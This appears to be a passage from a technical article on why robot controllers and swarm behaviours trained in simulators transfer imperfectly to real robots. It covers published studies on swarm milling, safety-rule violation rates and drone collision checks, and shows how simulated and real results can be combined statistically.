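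The real robots had a *hardware protection layer* to prevent damage. When it detected a possible collision, it overrode the controller and turned the robot on the spot until the way was clear. The simulator had no such layer and allowed robots to bump into each other.

| Mission | How the robots scored | Effect of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Stay close together | Worse, because robots stopped further apart |
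| Full Speed | Drive as fast as possible | Worse, because robots slowed down and turned away |
| Controlled Speed | Keep an average of 0.1 m/s | Better than in simulation |
| Standing Still | Don't drive | Little effect |
| Dispersion | Spread out | Little effect, because robots rarely met |

A missing component changes what the robots do, and the mission determines whether that change is good or bad. For a small change Δv in average speed, the score J changes by roughly

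ΔJ ≈ (∂J/∂v) × Δv

The layer makes Δv negative. In Full Speed, a higher speed always scores better (the slope ∂J/∂v is positive), so the score falls. In Controlled Speed, the slope is positive below 0.1 m/s and negative above it.

If the target speed is 0.10 m/s and the layer stops robots from driving forward 30% of the time, a swarm that would average 0.20 m/s slows to 0.14 m/s, which is closer to the target. A swarm that would average exactly 0.10 m/s slows to 0.07 m/s and does worse. The layer can therefore help a poor controller and harm a good one, which may reverse their ranking. The learned controllers for Controlled Speed were poor in simulation, where they randomly stopped and started instead of holding a steady speed.

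A better score in reality is therefore not evidence that the simulator is accurate. Kraus and Kuckling believe their controllers would transfer well if the simulator included the layer, but they did not isolate its effect. The real arena was also smaller, at 2 by 4 metres instead of 4 by 4, which left the robots less space to avoid each other. The real controllers chose a new command ten times a second, instead of once a second in simulation. Simulating the same controllers with and without the layer, in a 2 by 4 metre arena, would show how much of the change the layer explains.

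### Varying the simulator during training

In domain randomisation, a controller's score is its average over all the simulated variations. Suppose one controller scores 100 when friction is low and 20 at each of four other levels, while another scores 70 at all five. A search using only the low-friction simulator would select the first, but a search over all five levels would select the second because its average is 70, compared with 36 for the first.

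Using several versions of the simulator only protects against errors that differ between them. If every version lets robots slide freely along walls, or lacks the protection layer, a controller can exploit that in all of them. Hasselmann's nine methods all trained controllers with noise and random starting positions, and the controllers still failed on the real robots.

### A simpler model fitted to a real robot

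A less detailed simulator gives a controller fewer details to exploit. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested this on a single four-legged robot, Spot, which had to find its way through an office lobby using a depth camera. They trained some controllers with full physics, which computed the forces on the legs 240 times per simulated second, and others with a simple motion model that moved the robot to wherever its commanded speed would take it after one second.

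Each type of controller made 15 real runs over the same five routes. The controllers trained with the simple model reached the goal every time. Those trained with full physics in one simulator succeeded in 60% of simulated runs but 40% of real ones. Those trained with full physics in the other succeeded in 20% of simulated runs and about two thirds of real ones, so the simulated scores ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

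The team then commanded the real Spot to move at random speeds and recorded 6,000 differences between commanded and actual speed. They fitted bell curves to these errors and added them to the simple model during training. In simulation, the controllers trained this way succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 93% for one trained without the errors. On the real robot, they again reached every goal and took shorter routes. Path efficiency, which is 100% for a robot that always succeeds by the shortest route, rose from about 83% to as much as 89%.

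Besides overfitting, speed helps explain the result. The simple model ran so much faster that its controllers got ten times as much practice in less than half the training time. The simple model also worked because Spot's built-in software handles the legs well. Truong and colleagues say the approach doesn't suit tasks that depend on contact, such as handling objects with fingers or learning to walk. By the same reasoning, it would not suit a swarm whose robots push against each other, although Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found in *Simulate Less, Expect More* that coarse simulators can be enough to produce a group pattern.

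### Repairing the simulator from real trials

The simplest way to use real trials is to test several of the leading controllers instead of only the winner. In the example with 1,000 controllers, the simulated winner has an average real score of 73. Testing the top ten on real robots and keeping the best would raise this to about 80, if each test measures the real score exactly. The best of all 1,000 would score 82.

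Real trials can also correct the simulator. In *RoboBuilder* (November 2026), Nehme, Nam and colleagues had AI coding agents design small robots from toy-like building parts, motors and 3D-printed pieces. Each robot had to cross an obstacle such as a ramp, a rope or a gap. The robots had no sensors to correct their course and ran a timed sequence of motor commands.

The team first built a simulator from public data about the parts. Fifteen robots that passed in simulation went on to the real course, and none crossed it in 44 tries. Tyres gripped less than expected, joints pulled apart and gears slipped out of place. An AI agent then asked for bench tests and compared videos of the real runs with the simulation. One type of pin, for example, resisted turning with a torque of 4.5 newton millimetres instead of the assumed 24.5. The agent kept a change to the simulator only if it also held up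 on videos not used for fitting.

After this repair, four AI agents designed new robots, and 57 of the 86 that passed in simulation also crossed the real course.

| Difficulty | Passed in simulation | Also crossed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| Level 2 | 28 | 19 (68%) |
| Level 3 | 19 | 8 (42%) |

The rise from 0 of 15 to 57 of 86 compares different designs, so it doesn't measure the effect of the repair alone. The criterion is also generous, because a robot had up to three tries and needed to succeed only once. Even so, a third of the new designs that passed in the repaired simulator failed on real robots, although the simulator had correctly predicted 35 of 38 earlier runs (92%), most of which it had been fitted to. The design agents may have found some of its remaining errors, though new and harder designs could also explain the failures.

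In the last step, the agents received a video of each of the 18 failures at the first two levels, with each failure going to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent could adjust its copy of the simulator and then redesign the robot. A redesign also had to pass at least three of five simulations with varied motor strength and other uncertain values. After one round, five failures remained, and the share of working robots at these levels had risen from 73% to 93%. Because the agents had seen the failures on the same course, this shows that they could recover from a known failure, but it doesn't show that their next new design would work. Nehme and colleagues did not separate the benefit of correcting the simulator from that of watching the video.

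Correcting a simulator is slow, since building and testing 135 robots took an estimated 240 hours. For swarms, Hasselmann and colleagues warn that corrections based on one set of controllers and missions may not carry over to others. RoboBuilder's machines and Truong's Spot also ran alone. A simulator corrected with data from such runs would still not model the friction between robots that made the e-pucks get stuck in crowds, so trials for a fleet have to include robots that come into contact with each other.

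## Predicting group patterns with a coarse simulator

A search for high scores in a simulator exploits whatever the simulator makes too easy. In 2023, Vega and colleagues proposed preventing this by giving the simulated robots worse motors and sensors than the real ones have. If a swarm of these weaker robots can still form a pattern, such as a rotating circle, the real swarm should be able to form it too. The method is for engineers who want to know whether a pattern will appear and don't need to know where each robot will be. A 2025 revision of the paper keeps the same method and experiments.

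### One sensor and one rule

The team's example is *milling*, in which robots follow one another around a circle. Each robot drives forward at a constant speed v and turns at a constant rate ω, left if its forward sensor detects another robot and right if it doesn't.

The robots need no memory, map or radio. In a clockwise mill, the next robot is ahead and slightly to the right. A robot that can't see the next one turns right until it comes into view, then turns left until it disappears. Each robot therefore keeps the next one at the right-hand edge of its view, and the group moves in a circle.

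Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2023), in *Indirect Swarm Control*, worked out when a perfect mill can last. Suppose N robots are evenly spaced on a circle of radius R. The line from one robot to the next is 2R sin(π/N) long, and it lies at an angle of π/N to the robot's direction of travel. The sensor sees as far as γ across an angle φ, half of it to each side. In a perfect mill, the next robot is exactly at the far corner of this view, which gives

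φ = 2π/N and R = γ / (2 sin(π/N))

The robots must also turn tightly enough, so their turning radius, v/ω, can't be larger than R. For example, six robots that see 1 metre ahead across 60 degrees can hold a circle of radius 1 metre. These conditions keep an undisturbed circle going but don't guarantee that the robots will find it. Robots can also mill less perfectly in other settings.

### Measuring the robots and making them worse

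The 2023 experiment used Flockbots, two-wheeled robots 15 cm across. Vega and colleagues first timed five of them over a two-metre track and published a sample of three. Those three drove 11% to 14% too slowly when programmed to drive at 25 mm/s, but only 3% too slowly at 50 mm/s. The team also mapped the area in which one robot's infrared sensor detected another at least 80% of the time. With no robot nearby, the sensor falsely detected one 5% to 8% of the time. The program read the sensor and set a new turn every 130 milliseconds.

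The team then built a simple two-dimensional simulator. It multiplies each robot's speed and turning rate by factors drawn from a wider range than the measured one. The simulated robots see a smaller area than the real ones and make a decision every 130 milliseconds, the measured interval. Before using the simulator, the team checked that a simulated robot could take every path that a real one could.

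Next, they simulated nine robots at many combinations of speed and turning rate and judged each result by eye. This gave them a map with four regions, in which the robots milled steadily, went round but kept colliding, jammed together, or drifted apart. The team calls the map a *phase diagram*, after the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures water is ice, liquid or steam. All the simulated robots started close together and facing outwards, because robots scattered at random sometimes never saw another robot and circled alone.

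Finally, the team tested the map on hardware. They chose the middle of the milling region, where each robot drives at 0.15 m/s and turns at 0.75 radians per second, and the nine real robots milled in their first run together. Across nine combinations of speed and turning rate, the simulation and the real robots agreed in five. In the other four, only the real robots milled.

A second map, in *Indirect Swarm Control*, varied the number of robots. It predicted that Flockbots, whose sensors have only a 12-degree field of view, would form a good circle only in groups of at least nine. Runs with 4 to 11 robots confirmed this. The map also predicted that the circle would break up at 31 robots, but the team had only 11, too few to test this or to check the formula for the radius, which would have required 30.

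### When the simulated robots fail

The method depends on an inequality that Vega and colleagues hope will hold:

B_real(E) ≥ B_sim(E)

E is the whole set-up, including the number of robots, their speed and the quality of their sensors. B is the probability that the pattern forms given enough time. If the pattern nearly always forms in simulation, it should nearly always form in reality.

The nine Flockbot tests fit the inequality, since the real robots milled at every setting where the simulated ones had. But the simulated robots did not mill in four of the tests, so at most five could have exposed a violation. Five successes out of five are weak evidence, because even if the real robots failed to mill at 45% of the settings where the simulation predicted milling, five successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

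The inequality also doesn't cover settings where the simulated robots fail, yet the team relied on such failures when it gave up on two other types of robot. One was a small airship, which air currents and other disturbances pushed about too much. The other was the SMARS robot, which had very poor sensors. Neither type formed the pattern in simulation, and Vega and colleagues concluded that the real ones never could have. That doesn't follow, because the simulated robots were deliberately worse than the real ones, and real Flockbots had milled at four settings where simulated ones could not. Simulating the airships and SMARS robots with their measured errors, without exaggerating them, would have been a fairer test.

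Making individual robots worse does not always make the swarm worse. Vega and colleagues mention bumblebee nests, which keep a steady temperature because different bees start fanning at different temperatures. A simulator that exaggerated the differences between bees might make the nest look more stable than it is. In the simulations of Kilobots seeking a light, robots with a moderate turning bias did better than robots with none. In the formula for a perfect mill, a narrower field of view requires more robots, so weakening the simulated sensor may move the milling region on the map instead of shrinking it.

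A harsh simulator also exaggerates only the errors its builders included. In the Flockbot simulator, the same factor applies to each robot's left and right turns, so no factor can represent a robot that pulls to the left and therefore turns left faster than right.

Vega, Zhu and colleagues later made a more modest claim in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024). They say that a map that matched five of nine physical experiments had "only 50% model confidence", but argue that the 56 simulations behind it were still worthwhile because they showed which physical experiments to try first. The evidence supports this claim better than it supports the group's earlier inequality.

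### A circle of six and a circle of seven

The 2024 work used TurboPis, small wheeled robots that detected one another by using cameras to spot the green ball on each robot's roof. Six of them milled in a circle within the first few attempts. In one run, a faulty robot kept failing to see the robot in front and drifted inwards, which broke the circle, but the robots then formed it again.

In *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2026, first released in October 2025), Vega, Mattson and colleagues tested how far the milling pattern's range extends. They ran ten simulations for each setting and counted the result as milling only if the robot furthest from the centre was at most 1% further out than the nearest. The map predicted stable milling with both six and seven TurboPis. Seven real robots formed a circle, but it gradually broke apart.

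A harsh simulator is meant to prevent this kind of failure, but this simulator wasn't harsh. Its robots reacted almost continuously, and the paper describes no exaggerated errors in the map. The result is therefore a warning about idealised maps and doesn't refute the 2023 method.

The cause is uncertain, but missed detections are more likely than the time between decisions. A TurboPi turns only about one degree between camera readings and sees across 50 degrees, so that delay probably wasn't the cause. By the formula, a 50-degree view suits 7.2 robots, so seven is close to the perfect mill, in which each robot sees the next one only at the far corner of its view. Real sensors tend to be least reliable there, and the faulty robot of 2024 showed that one robot's missed detections can break the circle.

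A second pattern, *diffusion*, was much more robust. Robots back away from anything they see and otherwise turn on the spot, until they are evenly spread out. Eight TurboPis did so in every trial. In simulation, diffusion had appeared at every speed and turning rate on the map, while milling appeared only in a narrow band of settings. The range of settings that produce a pattern in simulation may therefore be a better guide to whether real robots will reproduce it than a single successful simulation, at least for patterns that tolerate small errors.

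### Patterns that only the simulator produced

Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*, used a program to search for patterns that nobody had specified, whereas Vega's team knew which pattern it wanted. Each of their eight 3D-printed robots had one forward sensor and a controller made of four numbers: a speed and a turning rate for when another robot was in view, and a second pair for when none was. The search favoured controllers whose simulated behaviour looked unlike anything it had already found.

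The team ran the search in two versions of the simulator. The default version let robots drive at their top speed of 20 cm/s and slide along walls and past each other without friction. For the measured version, the team staged collisions between real robots and adjusted the simulated friction until the simulated collisions looked like the real ones. They also limited the robots to 9 cm/s, because faster robots could miss one another.

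| Simulator used for the search | Controllers tested on real robots | Worked first time | Worked within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| Default | 18 | 4 | 5 |

Two patterns appeared only in the default simulator. In one, the robots slid along the walls, and in the other they circled loosely around the centre of the group. Neither worked on the real robots, which caught on the walls and on each other. (Mattson and colleagues call the loose pattern milling, and their name for the tidy circle of Vega's experiments is cyclic pursuit.)

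The comparison is slightly uneven because half of the 30 controllers came from a search that used a different measure of novelty, and controllers from the default simulator could command speeds at which the real sensors failed. Still, the difference is large, and the missing friction explains the two false patterns.

The study supports measuring the robots more strongly than it supports exaggerating their faults. The team set the simulated friction to match what they saw, without exaggerating it. Exaggerating errors in speed or sensing would not have helped, because robots still slide in a simulator without friction. Even with the measured simulator, a third of the controllers failed at the first attempt and three failed in all three attempts, so success in such a simulator does not guarantee success on real robots.

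Mattson and colleagues also improved the robots where that was easier than modelling their faults. The original infrared sensor missed another robot 25 cm away half the time, so they added a laser sensor with a 2-metre range. They fitted bump shields because collisions with exposed wheels had caused pile-ups.

### The same code on three kinds of robot

The studies of milling mostly recorded whether a pattern formed. In *Reality and Perceptual Gaps in Expressive Swarm Robotics*, Imran, Abdalwhab and colleagues (2026) measured what else changes when the same program runs on different robots. They had built three swarms for public performances between 2022 and 2024. The Sushis are 2 cm tabletop robots, the Doodies are human-scale wheeled robots with an arm, and the CrazyCognies are 30 cm flying robots in protective cages.

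Imran and colleagues compared the real swarms with one another, not with a simulator, but their results show what a simulator can get wrong even if it runs exactly the right program.

In the Fireworks behaviour, the robots alternate between gathering and scattering, switching after a set number of control steps. At each control step, the program reads the robots' positions and sends a new command. Pursuit uses the same turning rule as milling. The team recorded each behaviour three times on each swarm.

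| | Sushis | Doodies | CrazyCognies (flying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks, time per cycle | 12.0 s | 7.6 s | 26.9 s |
| Fireworks, control steps per cycle | not reported | 157–161 | 158 |
| Control steps per second | not reported | 21 | 5.9 |
| Fireworks, radial index | +0.65 | +0.57 | +0.16 |
| Pursuit, radius of circle | 0.11 m | 1.4 m | 1.6 m |
| Pursuit, time per lap | 7.9 s | 58 s | 101 s |
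| Pursuit, radial index | −0.90 | −0.61 | −0.19 |

The Fireworks pattern appeared on all three swarms, but the longest cycle lasted three and a half times as long as the shortest. For the Doodies and the flying robots, the control rate explains the difference:

seconds per cycle = control steps per cycle / control steps per second

This gives 159 / 21 = 7.6 seconds for the Doodies and 158 / 5.9 = 26.8 seconds for the flying robots, which almost exactly match the measured times. If the Sushis also took 158 steps per cycle, their program must have run at about 13 steps per second, but Imran and colleagues don't report the rate.

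A simulator that ran the same program at ten steps per simulated second would predict a cycle of about 16 seconds for both the Doodies and the flying robots. It would correctly predict the pattern and the number of steps, but its cycle would be twice as long as the Doodies' and just over half as long as the flying robots'.

A slower control rate can also change the size of a pattern, because the robots travel for longer in each phase. Over one Fireworks cycle, the spread of the flying group changed by 79% of its typical value, compared with 27% for the Doodies. Their speeds were not very different, at 166 and 130 mm/s, so the longer phases probably account for much of the gap.

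The flying robots also moved in different directions. In Fireworks, the Doodies and Sushis travelled out from the centre and back along nearly the same line, while the flying robots flew loops and seldom returned the way they had come. The radial index in the table measures this. If α is the angle between a robot's motion and the direction straight out from the centre, then

radial index = average of cos 2α

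The index is +1 when all motion is directly towards or away from the centre, −1 when it is all around the centre, and 0 when neither direction dominates. The flying robots' index of +0.16 is what it would be if every robot always moved at 40 degrees to the line through the centre, where 45 degrees would give zero. The Doodies' +0.57 corresponds to about 28 degrees.

In Pursuit, a robot flying directly around a circle of 1.6 metres radius at 153 mm/s would complete a lap in 66 seconds. The robots took 101 seconds, because much of their motion did not carry them around the circle.

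Imran and colleagues don't identify the cause. Scale alone can't explain it, since both the smallest and the largest robots kept a clear direction. Position error doesn't seem to explain it either, since the flying robots' typical error was 8 cm, compared with 11 to 15 cm for the Doodies. In the third behaviour, which makes robots settle at a fixed distance from one another, the Sushis almost stopped and the Doodies slowed to 40 mm/s, but the flying robots kept moving at 148 mm/s. This suggests that the flying robots had trouble stopping or changing direction, which a model that moves each robot exactly as commanded would not reproduce.

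Whether a pattern transferred also depends on how it is defined. Imran and colleagues counted Fireworks and Pursuit as having transferred because they could still measure the right kind of motion on every swarm. A common measure of milling equals 1 when all the robots circle in the same direction, and researchers who study fish schools require at least 0.65 to call a group milling. The Doodies and Sushis settled at 0.98 or more, but the flying robots reached only about 0.5, so they were not milling by the fish standard. However, that standard comes from groups of 30 to 300 fish, and these recordings had only four to six robots.

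### Ratios, metres and seconds

Dimensional analysis helps explain why a coarse simulator can predict that robots will mill and still get the circle's size and timing wrong. If collisions play no part, milling depends on the speed v, the turning rate ω, the sensor's range γ and angle φ, the number of robots N and the time between decisions Δt. Whether the pattern forms can't depend on the choice of units, so it depends only on combinations in which the units cancel:

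N, φ, v/(ωγ) and ωΔt

A simulator that gets these four numbers roughly right will usually predict correctly whether robots mill, as long as the setting is well inside the milling region. Near the edge, a small error can change the prediction, so the predicted limits of the region are less reliable than predictions for its middle.

Size and timing have no such margin, because an error in range or speed changes them directly. The six robots that see 1 metre ahead circle at a radius of 1 metre, and at 0.25 m/s complete a lap in 25 seconds. If a harsh simulator cuts their range to 0.8 metres, the formula gives a radius of 0.8 metres and a lap of 20 seconds. The simulated robots still mill, but both numbers are 20% too low. An engineer who needs accurate values has to restore the measured range in the simulator.

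The last combination, ωΔt, is the angle a robot turns between decisions. At the tested setting, a Flockbot turned 5.6 degrees, nearly half of its 12-degree view, in 130 milliseconds. A map drawn for robots that react instantly would leave out this angle.

Slow reactions also affect swarms that people control directly. *Fluidic Body* (2026) describes robots that follow the movements of a user's hand. In a demonstration with physical robots, the most common complaint was delay, but the same controller did not draw that complaint in virtual reality. The radio link allowed only one command every 100 milliseconds, and the two-wheeled robots had to turn before they could move.

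Delay can also create patterns. *Time delay in the 1d swarmalator model* (2026) analyses idealised agents that move and synchronise with one another, and adds the delay in their interactions as a third axis of the map. The agents can then enter a family of unsteady group states that don't occur without delay. A simulator whose agents respond instantly would not reveal these states, even if its simulated sensors and motors were made worse.

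## Predicting how often robots break a safety rule

A robot can enter an area that must stay clear even when the swarm forms the right pattern. A safety engineer needs to know how often this will happen, and a simulator that predicts the pattern correctly may still get the rate wrong. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) checked one rule of this kind in two simulators and on real robots.

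### Keeping a fire exit clear

Five robots, each 25 cm across, worked in a model cloakroom 3.7 metres square. They wandered at random until they found one of three carriers (platforms for coats and bags) and took it to a delivery area along the right-hand wall. The fire exit was in the bottom left corner. A red zone of 85 by 185 cm lay in front of it, and an amber zone 50 cm wide surrounded the red zone. The safety rule was that no robot may enter the red zone and no more than one robot may enter the amber zone at any time.

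In the low-fidelity simulator, the robots detect objects perfectly and have an extra 5 cm of clearance when they avoid one another. The high-fidelity simulator computes friction and collisions, adds noise, and runs the same code as the real robots. Runs lasted 200 seconds at every level.

| Level | Runs | Time with a robot in the red zone | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulation | 1,000 | 14 s | 0.07 |
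| High-fidelity simulation | 10 | 46 s | 0.23 |
| Real robots | 5 | 73 s | 0.37 |

The share in the last column is the chance of finding a robot in the red zone at a random moment, such as when a fire breaks out. It isn't the probability that a run breaks the rule, which Abeywickrama and colleagues don't report. The two are related:

share of time = P(a run breaks the rule) × average share of time in the runs that break it

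The last factor can't be larger than one, so if the averages are accurate, the probability that a run breaks the rule is at least 7%, 23% and 37% at the three levels. It could be far higher, because a share of 0.23 could mean either that a robot blocks the zone for the whole of about one run in four or that every run includes 46 seconds of blocking.

The paper gives no confidence intervals either. For the simulators, the team merged all runs into one average history of 200 one-second steps, which hides how much the runs differed. If the time in the red zone had a standard deviation of 40 seconds between runs, the 95% margin of error for the mean would be about ±50 seconds for the five real runs and ±29 seconds for the ten high-fidelity ones. The 27-second gap between them could then be due to chance. Even if all five real runs broke the rule, the 95% interval for the violation probability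 would range from 48% to 100%.

The tracking system adds some uncertainty because its cameras lost sight of robots under carriers. Position data were available only 79% to 90% of the time, and the longest gap lasted 22.8 seconds.

More than one robot was in the amber zone for an average of 11 seconds in high-fidelity simulation and 44 seconds in reality. These figures are less reliable. The team counted a robot in the red zone as also being in the amber zone, so at least one robot should have been in amber for 46 seconds or more of the high-fidelity run. But the reported times for one robot (31 seconds) and for several (11 seconds) add up to only 42 seconds.

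The team checked the simulated histories with PRISM, a program that searches a mathematical model for states that break a rule. Its results are exact for the model but can't be more accurate than the simulation behind it. The robots broke the rule at all three levels, which is enough to justify a redesign. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a radio beacon at the exit that robots would avoid. But the performance gap is too large to ignore when predicting how often robots break the rule, because the low-fidelity rate is about a fifth of the real one.

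### Which differences the team explained

Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the difference between the two simulators partly to the robots' programs, which handle random walking, collision avoidance and localisation differently. The simulators also model motion and contact differently, and delivered carriers disappear in one but stay on the floor in the other. The team did not vary these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

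The simulated and real robots ran the same code, so the code can't explain the gap between the high-fidelity simulator and reality. The team attributes the gap to the robots' random walks and to small simulation errors that build up over a run. They don't identify these errors or explain why the real robots spent longer in both zones. They suggest that the gap might shrink with more runs, but any consistent error in motion or sensing would remain.

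A second rule required that fewer than 10% of the robots stand still outside the delivery area for more than ten seconds. In a swarm of five, one such robot breaks the rule. The team checked this rule only in the low-fidelity simulator, so the simulated violation rate can't be compared with a real one.

High-fidelity runs are slow, which limits how many can be done. *SimFusion* saves time by using driving scenarios run in both a simple and a detailed simulator to learn to predict when their safety results will differ. It then uses the detailed simulator only for scenarios where it predicts a difference. It found 2.1 times as many failures, confirmed in the detailed simulator, as testing there alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. However, it searches for dangerous scenarios, so the share of its runs that fail doesn't indicate how often failures occur in ordinary traffic.

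### Collision warnings over an unreliable radio

A simulated safety test can also be too optimistic because its robots communicate perfectly. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) shows how much imperfect communication matters, using outdoor flights of eight small drones. Every half second, each drone calculates a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for GPS error, and broadcasts it to the others. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers.

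To force collisions, the team interrupted a mission and sent all the drones to the same point at the same altitude. The drones detected all 140 attempted collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

If the 140 attempts were independent, this result would put the miss rate below about 2% with 95% confidence. They weren't, because one command sent the whole swarm to the same point. The paper also reports 140 vehicle flights in total, including six flights of all eight drones, so it probably counts each drone's attempt separately. If only the six full-swarm flights count as independent, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to 39%. Phillips and colleagues don't report how often the drones braked for no reason, although they warn that oversized boxes cause false alarms.

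Their simulator delivered every message without loss or delay. In the field, the drones received about 60% of the expected messages. Average delays ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, and the longest delay was 2.8 seconds. In half a second, two drones flying towards each other at 10 m/s get 10 metres closer. Delays varied much more for two of the drones than for the other six, although all eight had identical hardware and software.

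Frequent repetition makes up for lost messages. If each message has a 60% chance of arriving, the chance that at least one of five arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. The fifth message leaves four intervals after the first and then takes τ seconds to arrive. For it to arrive within the drones' forecast of T seconds, the interval between messages can be at most

(T − τ) / 4

With a four-second forecast and a half-second delay, the longest allowable interval is 0.875 seconds, so the team's half-second interval is short enough. With the longest delay of 2.8 seconds, the limit falls to 0.3 seconds, and half a second is too long. The formula in the paper adds the delay instead of subtracting it, so it allows intervals that are too long. The 99% figure also assumes that losses are independent, but interference could block several messages in a row.

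The network also limits the size of the swarm. Phillips and colleagues estimate that the drones' computers could handle nearly 4,000 neighbours, but that radio messages would collide and saturate the channel long before that. Eight drones send 16 messages a second, and 100 would send 200. The team never flew more than eight drones, so it did not measure this limit.

### Faulty runs in the count

A measured rate also depends on which trials it includes. In *RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026), a laboratory with a four-legged robot and small drones found that some recorded trials had not gone as planned. In one, a drone's emergency stop was still on, and the system recorded the drone sitting on the ground for 48 seconds. In another, the flight program finished without reporting an error although no drone had flown. Lorite-Mora built software that checks the robots before each trial and the recording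 afterwards, and counts only the trials that pass.

Lorite-Mora tested the software on simulated fleets of 5, 10 or 20 robots by reproducing four faults seen on real robots. Each simulated robot ran as a separate program, and one robot, chosen at random, received the fault.

| Fault | Faulty runs | Rejected | Report named only the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position stops updating | 30 | 30 | 29 |
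| Robot carries out the wrong mission | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| Software link to the robot fails | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Robot never moves | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The software also accepted all 60 fault-free runs. In the other five faulty runs, it named a second robot as well. In three of those, it did so because a ground robot on the wrong mission had pushed its neighbour.

These checks find only the faults they cover. In an earlier test with one simulated drone, the software accepted all ten runs in which a simulated world was left over from previous work. This fault and a similar one together raised the measured tracking error of a hovering drone by 28%. Lorite-Mora then added a check for the simulated world, which caught the problem. On real robots, the software refused all eight trials with deliberate faults and caught four unplanned problems, including a motor that did not start.

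Lorite-Mora chose how often to inject faults, so the experiment doesn't show how often they occur. A safety engineer needs both numbers. If a share f of runs includes a fault, the overall violation rate is

p = (1 − f) × p_healthy + f × p_faulty

If healthy fleets break a rule in 1% of runs, fleets with a faulty robot break it in 50%, and 4% of runs have a fault, the overall rate is about 3%, three times the healthy rate. Simulation with injected faults can help estimate how often faulty fleets break the rule, but the frequency of faults has to come from records of real operation. Discarding faulty runs makes sense when testing a controller, but it underestimates the rate for a fleet in service, where faults will still happen.

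### Correcting a simulated rate with real runs

A statistical method called *control variates* combines a few real runs with many simulated ones. An engineer simulates every real run from the same starting situation, simulates many further situations of the same kind, and calculates

estimate = real mean + β × (mean of all simulated runs − mean of the simulated runs paired with real ones)

Suppose that robots break a rule in 30 of 100 real runs and in 26 of the 100 paired simulations, and that in 24 pairs they break it in both runs. Over 10,000 simulated runs, they break it 30% of the time. The rate in the paired simulations is lower, so the real runs probably started from easier situations than usual. The best β is 0.84, which raises the estimate of the real rate from 30% to 30 + 0.84 × (30 − 26), or about 33.4%. Its standard error falls from 4.6 to 2.7 percentage points.

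The simulator's usefulness depends on ρ, the correlation between the real and simulated results of the same situation. The simulated rate doesn't have to be correct, because an error that is the same in every situation appears in both simulated means and cancels out.

To see why, suppose that simulation is unlimited, so that the simulator's overall mean is known exactly. Each real run then contributes its own result minus β times the amount by which its simulated partner differs from that mean. If σ_real and σ_sim are the standard deviations of the real and simulated results, the variance of one contribution is

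σ_real² − 2βρσ_real σ_sim + β²σ_sim²

The variance is smallest when β = ρσ_real/σ_sim, where it equals σ_real²(1 − ρ²). The correction therefore multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so n real runs give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) real runs without it.

| Correlation ρ | Variance left | Value of 100 real runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 104 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |

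*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much simulation reduces the variance of an estimate when the number of simulated runs is limited. With n pairs of real and simulated runs and k further simulated runs, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ²k/(n + k), where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. At a correlation of 0.8, 100 pairs and 900 extra simulations give the same precision as 236 real runs alone, compared with 278 if simulation were unlimited.

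### Results for cars and robots

Luo's team applied the correction to real driving and to a walking robot that had to follow speed commands. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) used a closely related method, *prediction-powered inference*, on a robot arm that picked up objects and moved them.

| Test | Real tests | Correlation | Gain |
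|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 82.9% less variance |
| Arm, controller trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% fewer real trials |
| Arm, general controller, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% fewer real trials |
| Walking robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | 0.3% less variance |
| Arm, general controller, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |

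For the car, the number of simulated runs limited how much the variance could fall. With 781 extra simulations, even a perfect correlation would have reduced it by only 85%.

For the walking robot, the team used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because those 50 runs could no longer be used in the estimate. The paper equates the improvement with 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the runs used for training.

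Badithela and colleagues fix β at 1. The simulator then reduces the variance only if ρ is greater than σ_sim/(2σ_real), which is 0.5 when real and simulated results vary equally, and increases it if ρ is lower. In return, their confidence intervals are guaranteed to contain the true rate as often as stated, even with few real tests. They found that intervals from the control-variates method could miss the true rate more often than stated. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since built prediction-powered inference into a test protocol for robot arms, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

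Engineers can't always recreate a real run's starting situation in simulation. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model to predict the result from information that is easy to collect, such as a photograph of the scene taken before the robot moves. The training data can come from simulators, older controllers or other countries. The final estimate uses only situations from the intended setting and corrects for the model's errors using real results held out of training.

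In a test of a route planner on German roads, using American data reduced the variance by 15% to 20%. Using data from five earlier versions of the planner reduced it by 38.4%, although that test used a detailed simulation in place of reality. The method also reduced the variance for a real robot arm that stacked blocks, using 100 real attempts, 5,000 simulated ones and 200 photographs of starting positions.

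### Why random choices weaken the correction

The correlation between simulated and real results can be low even when the simulator is a perfect copy of reality. If the real and simulated robots draw their random choices separately, the two runs share only their starting situation. The correlation then equals s, the share of the variance in the results that the starting situation accounts for. With s = 0.2, combining 100 real runs with a perfect simulator gives an estimate only about as precise as 104 real runs alone would.

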